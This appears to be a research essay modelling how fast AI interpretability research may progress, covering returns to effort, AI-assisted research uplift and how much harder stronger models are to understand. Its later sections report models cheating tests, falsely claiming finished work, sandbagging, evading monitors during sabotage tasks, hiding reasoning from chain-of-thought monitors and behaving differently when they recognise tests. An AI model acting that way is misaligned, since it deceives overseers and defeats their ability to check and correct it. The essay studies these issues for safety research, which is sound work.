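Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Let D be the total effort that a solution takes, and suppose that D lies somewhere between x and y. If people have no idea of the scale, they can treat every doubling within that range as equally likely to contain D. The logarithm of D then has a uniform distribution between ln x and ln y. The chance that effort z is enough is the fraction of that interval below ln z:

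P(D ≤ z) = (ln z − ln x) / (ln y − ln x) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose the effort needed lies between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance of success after 2,000 researcher-years is ln 20 / ln 10,000, or about 33%. Returns are logarithmic, so each further doubling adds 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 2,000 to 4,000 or from 200,000 to 400,000.

If researchers have already spent 2,000 researcher-years without success, the remaining range runs from 2,000 to 1,000,000, and the chance that another 2,000 will be enough is ln 2 / ln 500, or about 11%. The chance that one extra researcher-year solves the problem falls roughly in proportion to 1/z, where z is the number of researcher-years already spent.

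The result depends on the upper limit, which is usually a guess. Raising y to 100 million researcher-years lowers the first estimate from 33% to 22%. Because the problem might have no solution, the forecaster should also multiply the result by the chance that one exists. Cotton-Barratt also notes that a known but slow method changes the shape of the function, because the chance of success jumps once people could finish by brute force. Describing every neuron in a model might be such a method for some interpretability questions, if the descriptions were sufficient.

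Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extended the argument from one problem to a whole field. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 researcher-year each, ten that take about 10, and ten that take about 100. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, the three groups take roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, so each tenfold increase in total effort solves about ten more problems. As evidence for this pattern, Cotton-Barratt cites data on drug approvals and falling production costs, among others.

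The argument holds only if harder problems are not systematically more valuable and no single discovery matters far more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt also expects it to fail near the beginning or end of a field, and interpretability may still be near its beginning. Interpretability problems are also not independent. A better tool for reading activations could make hundreds of other questions easier, and progress would then be faster than logarithmic.

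### Easy gains and then exhaustion

New methods often produce quick results and then stop helping. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this pattern for AI agents that optimise algorithms. A robot picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but it can't reach the top of the tree. If h is the share of apples within its reach, then

share remaining = h e^(−v_H x_H − v_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−v_H x_H)

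The x terms are spending on humans and agents, and the v terms are how fast each finds apples per dollar. The first part of the formula covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and work ten times as fast per dollar as humans. If agents leave 62% of the apples unpicked on a given budget, humans would leave 74%. With twice the budget, agents would leave 60% and humans 55%. Agents pick almost no more apples with the extra money because nearly all the remaining ones are out of their reach. The cheapest plan is to use agents until humans would pick at least as many apples per extra dollar, and then switch to humans.

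The same formula can describe a new interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder might quickly explain the behaviours that depend on a few clear features and leave the rest to slower methods. The stock of knowledge would jump when the tool arrived and then grow at its earlier pace, until a better tool made it possible to explain another group of behaviours. Cunningham and Shetty call this pattern "punctuated equilibrium".

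If everyone can reach the whole tree, the model is compatible with the basic equation, and the share remaining is e^(−vx), where x is cumulative effort. Defining knowledge as I = (vx)^(1/β) gives the same long-run curve as the basic equation does for cumulative effort adjusted for duplication. The models differ when reach is limited, because a single number for knowledge no longer describes the state of the field. If two fields have explained the same number of behaviours, the one that has used up its easy cases will make slower progress with the same tools.

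Exhaustion can also happen at one stage of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary parts whose times add together. Suppose an explanation takes an expert ten hours to find and ten hours to verify. A tool that makes the search ten times faster reduces the total from 20 hours to 11, and even an instant search would only reduce it to 10. Measured progress would rise quickly and then stall until someone found a faster way to verify explanations.

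### Can a smooth curve describe a change of paradigm?

A critic could object that interpretability doesn't advance along any of these smooth curves. Researchers moved from neurons to features and then to tools that translate activations into text, and some now want to return to neurons. A change like this can make much of the earlier work less useful and raise questions that nobody was asking. A curve that assumes steady returns on effort would not have predicted when it would happen.

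Measuring progress in expert-hours largely resolves the part of the objection that concerns measurement. The time needed to explain a planted flaw can be compared across years, whether the expert uses neurons, features or text. The cost of describing neurons is more open to the objection, because a new paradigm could show that neurons were the wrong thing to describe. A change of paradigm therefore threatens forecasts of full reverse-engineering more than forecasts about particular safety questions.

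On timing, the usual reply is that total progress can be smooth even when individual discoveries are unpredictable. One example is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to Cunningham and Shetty, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. The average reduction was about 4% per record, but individual gains varied widely. A new optimiser called Muon cut the time by 21%, while two improvements found with AI help each saved around 1%. Cunningham and Shetty also expect frequent model releases to smooth out the jumps in AI-assisted research, since each release makes a few more problems solvable.

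The reply assumes that there are many discoveries and that none dominates. If discoveries are independent and equally valuable, and an average of n arrive each year, annual progress typically varies by 1/√n of its average. That is 10% with 100 discoveries a year and 50% with four. Interpretability has had only a few major new methods in the past decade. Even in AI algorithms, which have seen many more innovations, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they could reconstruct to two changes. A smooth function is probably adequate for the steady improvement of existing tools, but a forecast of more than a few years also needs an explicit probability that a new method will appear.

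The simplest way to include new methods in the function is to give them a constant chance of arriving. Suppose one arrives every 6.7 years on average and triples the stock of knowledge, with no progress in between. Average growth is then 30% a year, but there is a 47% chance of no new method within five years. After ten years the average stock is 20 times today's, while the median is only three times today's, because a few very successful futures raise the average. The function could also include research effort by having more effort raise the arrival rate.

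### Where the forecasts diverge

The table compares the shapes from the same starting point, showing the stock of knowledge as a multiple of today's. Staff grow by 30% a year, compute doubles every year, and the two have equal weights. Knowledge is currently growing at a continuously compounded 30% a year, with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.8 in the basic equation. All these inputs are illustrative or borrowed.

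| Shape | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic equation, σ = 2.58 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 52 |
| Basic equation, σ = 1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 32 |
| Basic equation, σ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Logarithmic returns | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Exhaustion at three times today's stock | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Rare new methods, 80% range | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 27 |

The logarithmic row assumes that effort has always grown at its present rate. Cumulative effort then grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows linearly, and so does the stock. In this row and the exhaustion row, σ is 1 and progress is proportional to effort.

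Over two years, the smooth shapes give nearly the same forecasts, and the largest uncertainty is whether a new method will arrive. At five years, whether returns are logarithmic or about to run out matters far more than σ. At ten years, the highest smooth forecast is 17 times the lowest, and changing σ alone changes the forecast by a factor of nearly three. σ would matter much sooner if AI systems multiplied the supply of labour while compute stayed fixed.

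Two years of panel results couldn't show which smooth shape is right, since an ordinary measurement error could hide the difference between 1.8 and 1.9. Five years of results could probably separate the basic equation from logarithmic returns. To detect exhaustion earlier, the organisers could record which flaws each new tool helps explain. If the gains keep coming from the same easy group while the hard flaws take as long to explain as before, the tool is probably close to its limit, even if the average time is still falling.

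## Adding AI systems that do interpretability research

AI agents now describe neurons and search models for planted flaws, so a measure of research effort that counts only people and experimental compute leaves out a growing part of the work. The same agents also speed up capability research, and most of the evidence about their effect comes from that research.

### How AI labour enters research effort

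Cunningham and colleagues add AI labour to research effort by counting effective AI researchers:

N = K e^(γq)

- K is the compute that runs the AI researchers.
- q is their model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.
- γ (gamma) measures how far a better model can make up for running fewer copies.

Research from 2023 implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so a model that scores one point higher is equivalent to having 16 to 35% more copies of the old one. If a laboratory minimises its costs, a 1% increase in the effective number of AI researchers raises research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of research spending, as with the other inputs. An extra index point therefore raises effort by γ times that share. Laboratories haven't published the share, but if it were 20%, an extra point would raise effort by 3 to 6%.

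A forecast needs the response to effective compute instead of index points, because effective compute is also the scale for measuring how hard a model is to understand. The automation elasticity, η (eta), is the percentage rise in interpretability research effort when the effective compute of the models assisting it rises by 1%. It is the product of two factors:

η = (rise in ln R per index point) × (index points gained per unit rise in ln E)

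E is effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the second factor at about 6.5 by regressing index scores on training compute. They assume that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more compute, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). With AI labour at 20% of spending, η would be between 0.20 and 0.39.

Research effort grows at

g_R = g_H + η g_E

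where g_H is the contribution of people and experimental compute, and g_E is the log growth rate of E. If E grew tenfold in a year, an η of 0.2 would multiply effort by 1.6 and an η of 0.5 would multiply it by 3.2, before any hiring. Estimates of η from surveys or trials usually include the effect of running more copies as well as better ones, so a forecaster who also added the growth of K would count it twice.

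E should refer to the models that interpretability researchers can use. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. If independent researchers get each model six months after company teams do, their effort grows just as fast but stays at a lower level. If the delay lengthens, their effort also grows more slowly.

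### The tasks that remain

AI speeds up some research tasks far more than others. Suppose that tasks which used to take a fraction f of the working time now go s times faster, and the rest take as long as before. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project goes 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% became instant, the project would go only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Automating 90% instead of 80% would double the maximum speedup to 10 times.

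Anthropic's figures on its own research give a rough idea of f. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

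If the 26% no longer took any human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, because supervision takes time. The ratings come from the company's own model.

The formula assumes that the mix of tasks needed for each result stays the same, which may be too strict. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If half of the work had been something other than coding, and coding had to stay in proportion to that other work, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as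 good and as concise as the old.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A commenter on Kwa's analysis describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. The same could happen in interpretability if agents ran many more experiments but nobody had better ideas about what to look for.

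### How much AI speeds up capability research

The best-known figure for research uplift comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly found any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain in research productivity over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 per point, or about 9%.

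They then asked whether this is enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms. With people and compute fixed, progress accelerates if r × (rise in ln R per point) × 6.5 exceeds 1. With r = 1, each point has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, so 9% is too little. In terms of η, the condition is r × η > 1. This threshold doesn't apply to interpretability, where η only determines how much of the growth in capabilities becomes extra research effort.

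Even 9% is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold uplift "very likely to be an overestimate", and Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if the speed-up were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered that very unlikely. The calculation also mixes two models, since staff answered about Mythos Preview but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

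Other surveys and trials found smaller gains. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Such impressions can be unreliable. In METR's trial in early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the original group and by 4% for new recruits, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thinks the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks that the trial missed.

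In November 2026, METR assessed Anthropic and concluded that its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

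METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Lorica adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check the parts that Anthropic redacted.

If AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Training compute also contributes to capabilities, so software progress must be two to three times faster to double the total. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas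 sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

Cotra's calculation implicitly sets λ to 1. With λ at 0.5, the value borrowed earlier for interpretability, the same speed-up would take 16 to 81 times the labour. The higher λ may be right for this kind of help, because Cotra has in mind researchers who each work ten times faster, and a faster researcher doesn't duplicate colleagues' work the way an additional one might. But thousands of copies of the same model working in parallel could well duplicate each other's work more than people do.

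### What AI has done in safety research

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for interpretability, but AI systems already do some of its work. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. The largest Gemma 3 model has to keep 286,000 neurons active for a single token. At five minutes per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year would take about 12 years to describe that many. The task formula doesn't capture this gain well, because nobody spent that time before agents made the work possible.

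AI auditors have a more mixed record, since those in AuditBench sometimes ignored useful tools or mistook noise for evidence.

AI agents did well on a safety problem with a defined score. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

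Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and showed models the work up to that point. A Claude judge that knew how the session ended preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers overall. Choosing the next step in a debugging session also gives quicker feedback than choosing a research programme.

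### Which interpretability tasks have a cheap check

These results fit the hypothesis that AI speeds up a task early if a computer can easily score the output. Anthropic sees this effect clearly when it asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

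Some interpretability tasks have checks almost as cheap, but others have none.

| Interpretability task | Automatic check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Whether the features help anyone understand the model |
| Describing a neuron | Predicting its activations on new text | What the neurons compute together |
| Tracing a circuit | Switching parts off and measuring the change in output | Other parts that can do the same job |
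| Finding a planted flaw | Comparing the answer with the known flaw | Whether natural flaws are harder to find |
| Explaining a natural behaviour | Predicting behaviour on new prompts | Rare situations outside the test |
| Choosing what to study | None in the short term | |
| Deciding that a model has no hidden aims | None | |

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that capability research is easier to automate than alignment research. Capability researchers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as behavioural tests and probes, and judge what it implies.

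The difference is probably real but smaller for interpretability than for alignment research as a whole. An interpretability researcher can rerun a network as often as necessary, change any activation and see what happens. Capability research also has parts that are expensive to check, such as whether a new architecture will still work at a much larger scale. Its main advantage is that its scores are closer to what developers want. A better benchmark score usually means a somewhat better model, while a lower reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether sparse autoencoders were useful.

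Suppose AI can do 80% of capability researchers' work and 50% of interpretability researchers' work, ten times faster in both cases. Capability researchers then work 3.6 times faster and interpretability researchers 1.8 times faster. But labour may be a larger part of research effort in interpretability. If its weight is 60% there and 30% in capability research, effort rises by a factor of 1.8^0.6, or about 1.4, in interpretability and 3.6^0.3, or about 1.5, in capability research. In this example, labour's larger weight in interpretability almost offsets the smaller speedup. Whether AI favours capability research therefore depends on how much each field relies on compute and on which tasks are easy to check.

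### Plausible results that are wrong

Faster research helps only if the results are correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people are systematically bad at judging them. Agents that learn from these judgements will therefore make errors that people tend not to notice.

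People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems' errors may be harder to catch. Training rewards agents for work that looks right, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file with "scheming" in its name, which reveals the test to the model being tested. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

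Errors can also be correlated, because copies of one model share the same weights and training. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all would miss the flaw if it were wrong, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Treating the studies as independent could therefore make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if each study was done competently.

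The effect of AI agents on the stock of knowledge depends on how much new results build on old ones. Suppose agents quadruple the number of findings but raise the false share from 10% to 30%. The number of true findings still rises 3.1-fold, but if a conclusion depends on ten earlier findings, the chance that all ten are true falls from 35% to 3%. Undetected errors therefore do more harm to full reverse-engineering, which has to combine very many descriptions, than to work on a particular safety question that a few experiments can answer.

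The best reply is that interpretability researchers can test their claims on the network itself. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected mistakes in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. When descriptions of Claude's activations pointed to faulty training data behind its Russian replies, researchers could look for that data. Human researchers spent a year and a half on sparse autoencoders with few rigorous comparisons against simpler methods. Agents could run such comparisons cheaply for every new method, and might have exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders sooner.

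This reply works well for explanations that make testable predictions. It is weaker for the conclusion that a model has no hidden aims, since a failure to find any could also mean the method doesn't work. Testing a method on planted flaws gives some evidence about how often it misses flaws, but natural flaws may differ. If the conclusion is wrong, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

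The time needed to check work can also limit how much AI systems speed up research. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It already uses an automated reviewer, and a retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. Automated review can help interpretability in the same way, but a reviewer from the same model family as the system that did the work may miss the same errors. If people still have to do checks that used to take 20% of research time, research can't go more than five times faster, however many agents work on it.

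### Converting uplift into η

Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a value for η directly. The fourfold uplift over 16 points is the first factor, and 6.5 points per unit of ln E is the second:

η = (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

This is a high-end case taken from capability research. It treats a self-reported gain in people's output as a gain in total research effort, although AI assistance adds no experimental compute. If labour has a weight of 60%, as in the earlier illustration, η falls to 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of uplift, using the same 16 points.

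| Assumed uplift | η if it applies to all effort | η if it applies only to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times, low end of METR's survey | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2 times, high end of METR's survey | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 times, Anthropic's poll | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 10 times, Cotra's estimate | below 0.94 | below 0.56 |

The last row gives only upper limits because Cotra's estimate is for models newer than Opus 4.8, which are more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rows based on METR's survey are probably a little high, because respondents thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Cotra's estimate covers only labour, so 0.56 is still a reasonable upper case for the average since early 2025, even with a tenfold uplift.

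The current value of η could be higher than the average. Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to add more effort as models improve. If uplift rose from 4 to 10 while the models gained six points (an illustrative number), η over that period would be about 0.6 even after applying the labour weight. But η will fall if compute becomes the bottleneck. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and fixed compute, 1% more labour initially adds 0.5% to effort, but only 0.09% once labour has grown tenfold.

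For interpretability, a sensible working range for the exponent on effective compute is 0.1 to 0.56, with 0.25 as a middle value. The range comes from capability research and general technical work, and the middle value is a judgement that allows for tasks whose results can't be checked easily. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then multiply interpretability effort by 1.3 to 3.6, with 1.8 as the middle value.

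### What a figure for interpretability would need

Researchers could test how much a newer model speeds up interpretability research by having teams improve an interpretability tool, half with help from last year's model and half with help from this year's. The organisers would score the tools on a hidden set of planted flaws and record how long each team took to reach a fixed score. Timing audits with and without AI help would be the easiest experiment, but it would measure how fast people can use existing methods, whereas research effort in the basic equation goes into producing better ones.

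Suppose the teams with the newer model took 60% as long as the teams with the older one, and the newer model scored eight index points higher. Then η would be ln(1/0.6) / 8 × 6.5, or about 0.42. If every team had the same supply of chips, this estimate would already include the effect of any compute bottleneck, so no separate labour weight would be needed. Recruitment should also be easier when everyone can use AI, because having to work without it may have kept some developers and tasks out of METR's trial.

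The main obstacle is finding enough teams. If the time that teams take typically varies by a factor of about 1.6, a trial needs roughly 24 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up. Those teams would make up much of a small field. The trial would need fewer teams if each one did two comparable tasks, one with each model.

The organisers would also have to allow for wrong results that pass the automatic scoring. Some months later, independent experts could recheck a random sample of each group's findings against the original models. If 90% of the findings held up in the group with the older model and 70% in the other group, the 1.67-fold speed-up in the example would shrink to 1.3-fold, and η would fall from 0.42 to about 0.21.

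## Estimating how much harder stronger models are to understand

More capable models can help with interpretability research, but they may also be harder to explain. The difficulty elasticity, δ (delta), measures this second effect. It is the percentage rise in the interpretability knowledge needed when the effective compute of the model under study, E, rises by 1%:

knowledge needed ∝ E^δ

The knowledge needed therefore grows at δ times the growth rate of effective compute.

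Without an estimate of δ, a forecaster could mistake steady progress for keeping up with stronger models. Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge grows at a continuously compounded 20% a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and δ is 0.25. After three years, researchers can explain 1.8 times as much with the same effort, but explaining the newest model requires 5.6 times as much knowledge. Explaining it therefore takes about three times as long as explaining the model that was newest at the start. Over the same period, the hours per explanation on a fixed panel of older models would fall by almost half.

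Researchers could measure δ directly by planting the same flaw in two open models from one family and investigating both with the same methods. If explaining the flaw took 10 hours on the smaller model and 15 hours on one with ten times the effective compute, δ would be ln 1.5 / ln 10, or about 0.18. No established estimate exists yet, so forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence.

A stronger model may take more work to understand because it is larger, reasons in ways that current tools handle badly, or behaves differently when it recognises a test. If each of these factors separately multiplies the hours needed, their elasticities sum to δ.

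### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The best measurements of how the difficulty of understanding a model grows with its size come from sparse autoencoders. These measurements date from 2024, before sparse autoencoders did disappointingly in comparisons with simpler methods, but few newer tools have comparable scaling laws.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4. They fitted an equation for the reconstruction error in terms of n, the number of features in the dictionary, and k, the number active at once. With k set to 32, their equation becomes

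error ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. The 0.20 is the error that would remain however large the dictionary, perhaps because some of the activations are noise or have a structure that features can't capture. At 16 million features, the equation gives an error of about 0.30, which is 0.10 above that minimum. Halving this 0.10 would take 71 times as many features, or more than a billion.

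Models other than GPT-4 seem to have similar exponents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports values of 0.12 to 0.18 for models that turn text into numerical summaries for search.

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family. With k fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary helped less. This is direct evidence that δ is above zero for this method, at least if reconstruction is the goal. When they inserted their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of its compute.

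Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, asked which concepts a dictionary captures. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

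The missing concepts were rare ones. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept if the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance of being included. A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

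The compute needed to train a dictionary grows faster than the number of features in it. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the amount of data needed to finish training grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so a dictionary ten times as large would need about 45 times as much compute. They expect the data requirement to grow faster eventually, because otherwise each feature would get almost no data. Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may grow in proportion to the number of features, in which case the larger dictionary would need 100 times as much compute. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

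Natural language autoencoders don't need the giant dictionary, but they also take more compute as the target model gets larger. The model that writes the descriptions is as large as the target, so each description takes roughly as much compute as having the target write a text of the same length.

### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works partly because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, information in a standard transformer can flow from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. An architecture that ran activations through the same layers several times before writing a token could do a longer series of steps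 without writing them out.

Newer models can do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tasks that it had to answer immediately. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

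The estimate is rough because the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone gave an implausible 2.5 hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter questioned that assumption. Different versions of it gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, all well above the figure for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 1% to 55%.

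Even the text a model processes may contain none of its reasoning. When the researchers added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens apparently let Astra do more computation, but a monitor reading them would have seen only numbers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across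 most output token lengths".

These tests mainly measure what Astra can hide when someone asks it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's written reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well be safer than Sol and still harder to understand. For forecasting, less readable text means that understanding the model depends more on tools that examine activations.

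Long agentic runs make those tools harder to use. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. The model had written that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions showed this suspicion less often than the text did, apparently because the sample usually missed the relevant passage. If the relevant passage takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 39% chance of including any of it. In a 50,000-token run, the chance is 5%, and raising it back to 39% would take about ten times as many descriptions.

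### Models that recognise tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 across 16 evaluations. Their tool flagged it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned it in writing. The tool also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. There were two such sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

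Models also seem to be increasingly aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and another model scored it, so better tools could account for some of the rise. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

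The figures still allow a rough calculation. If auditors discard every transcript in which awareness shaped a choice, they keep 65% for Mythos 5.1 and 57% for Mythos 5.2. Collecting 100 usable transcripts then takes 154 audits for Mythos 5.1 and 175 for Mythos 5.2, an increase of 14%. If we assume for illustration that Mythos 5.2 had three times the effective compute of Mythos 5.1, the elasticity from test awareness would be about 0.12 (ln 1.14 / ln 3).

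This calculation assumes that concealment wastes a growing share of the auditors' time, but concealment could instead make a method fail altogether. If a new model cut the success rate of an audit from 15% to 1%, the hours per success would rise 15-fold at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that even a copy of the model can't put some information into words, such as the trigger for an implanted backdoor. No constant value of δ describes failures like these well, so a forecaster should give them a separate probability.

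### Evidence that larger models are easier to read

Some parts of a network become clearer as it grows. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in separately trained models. They ran pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. In models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

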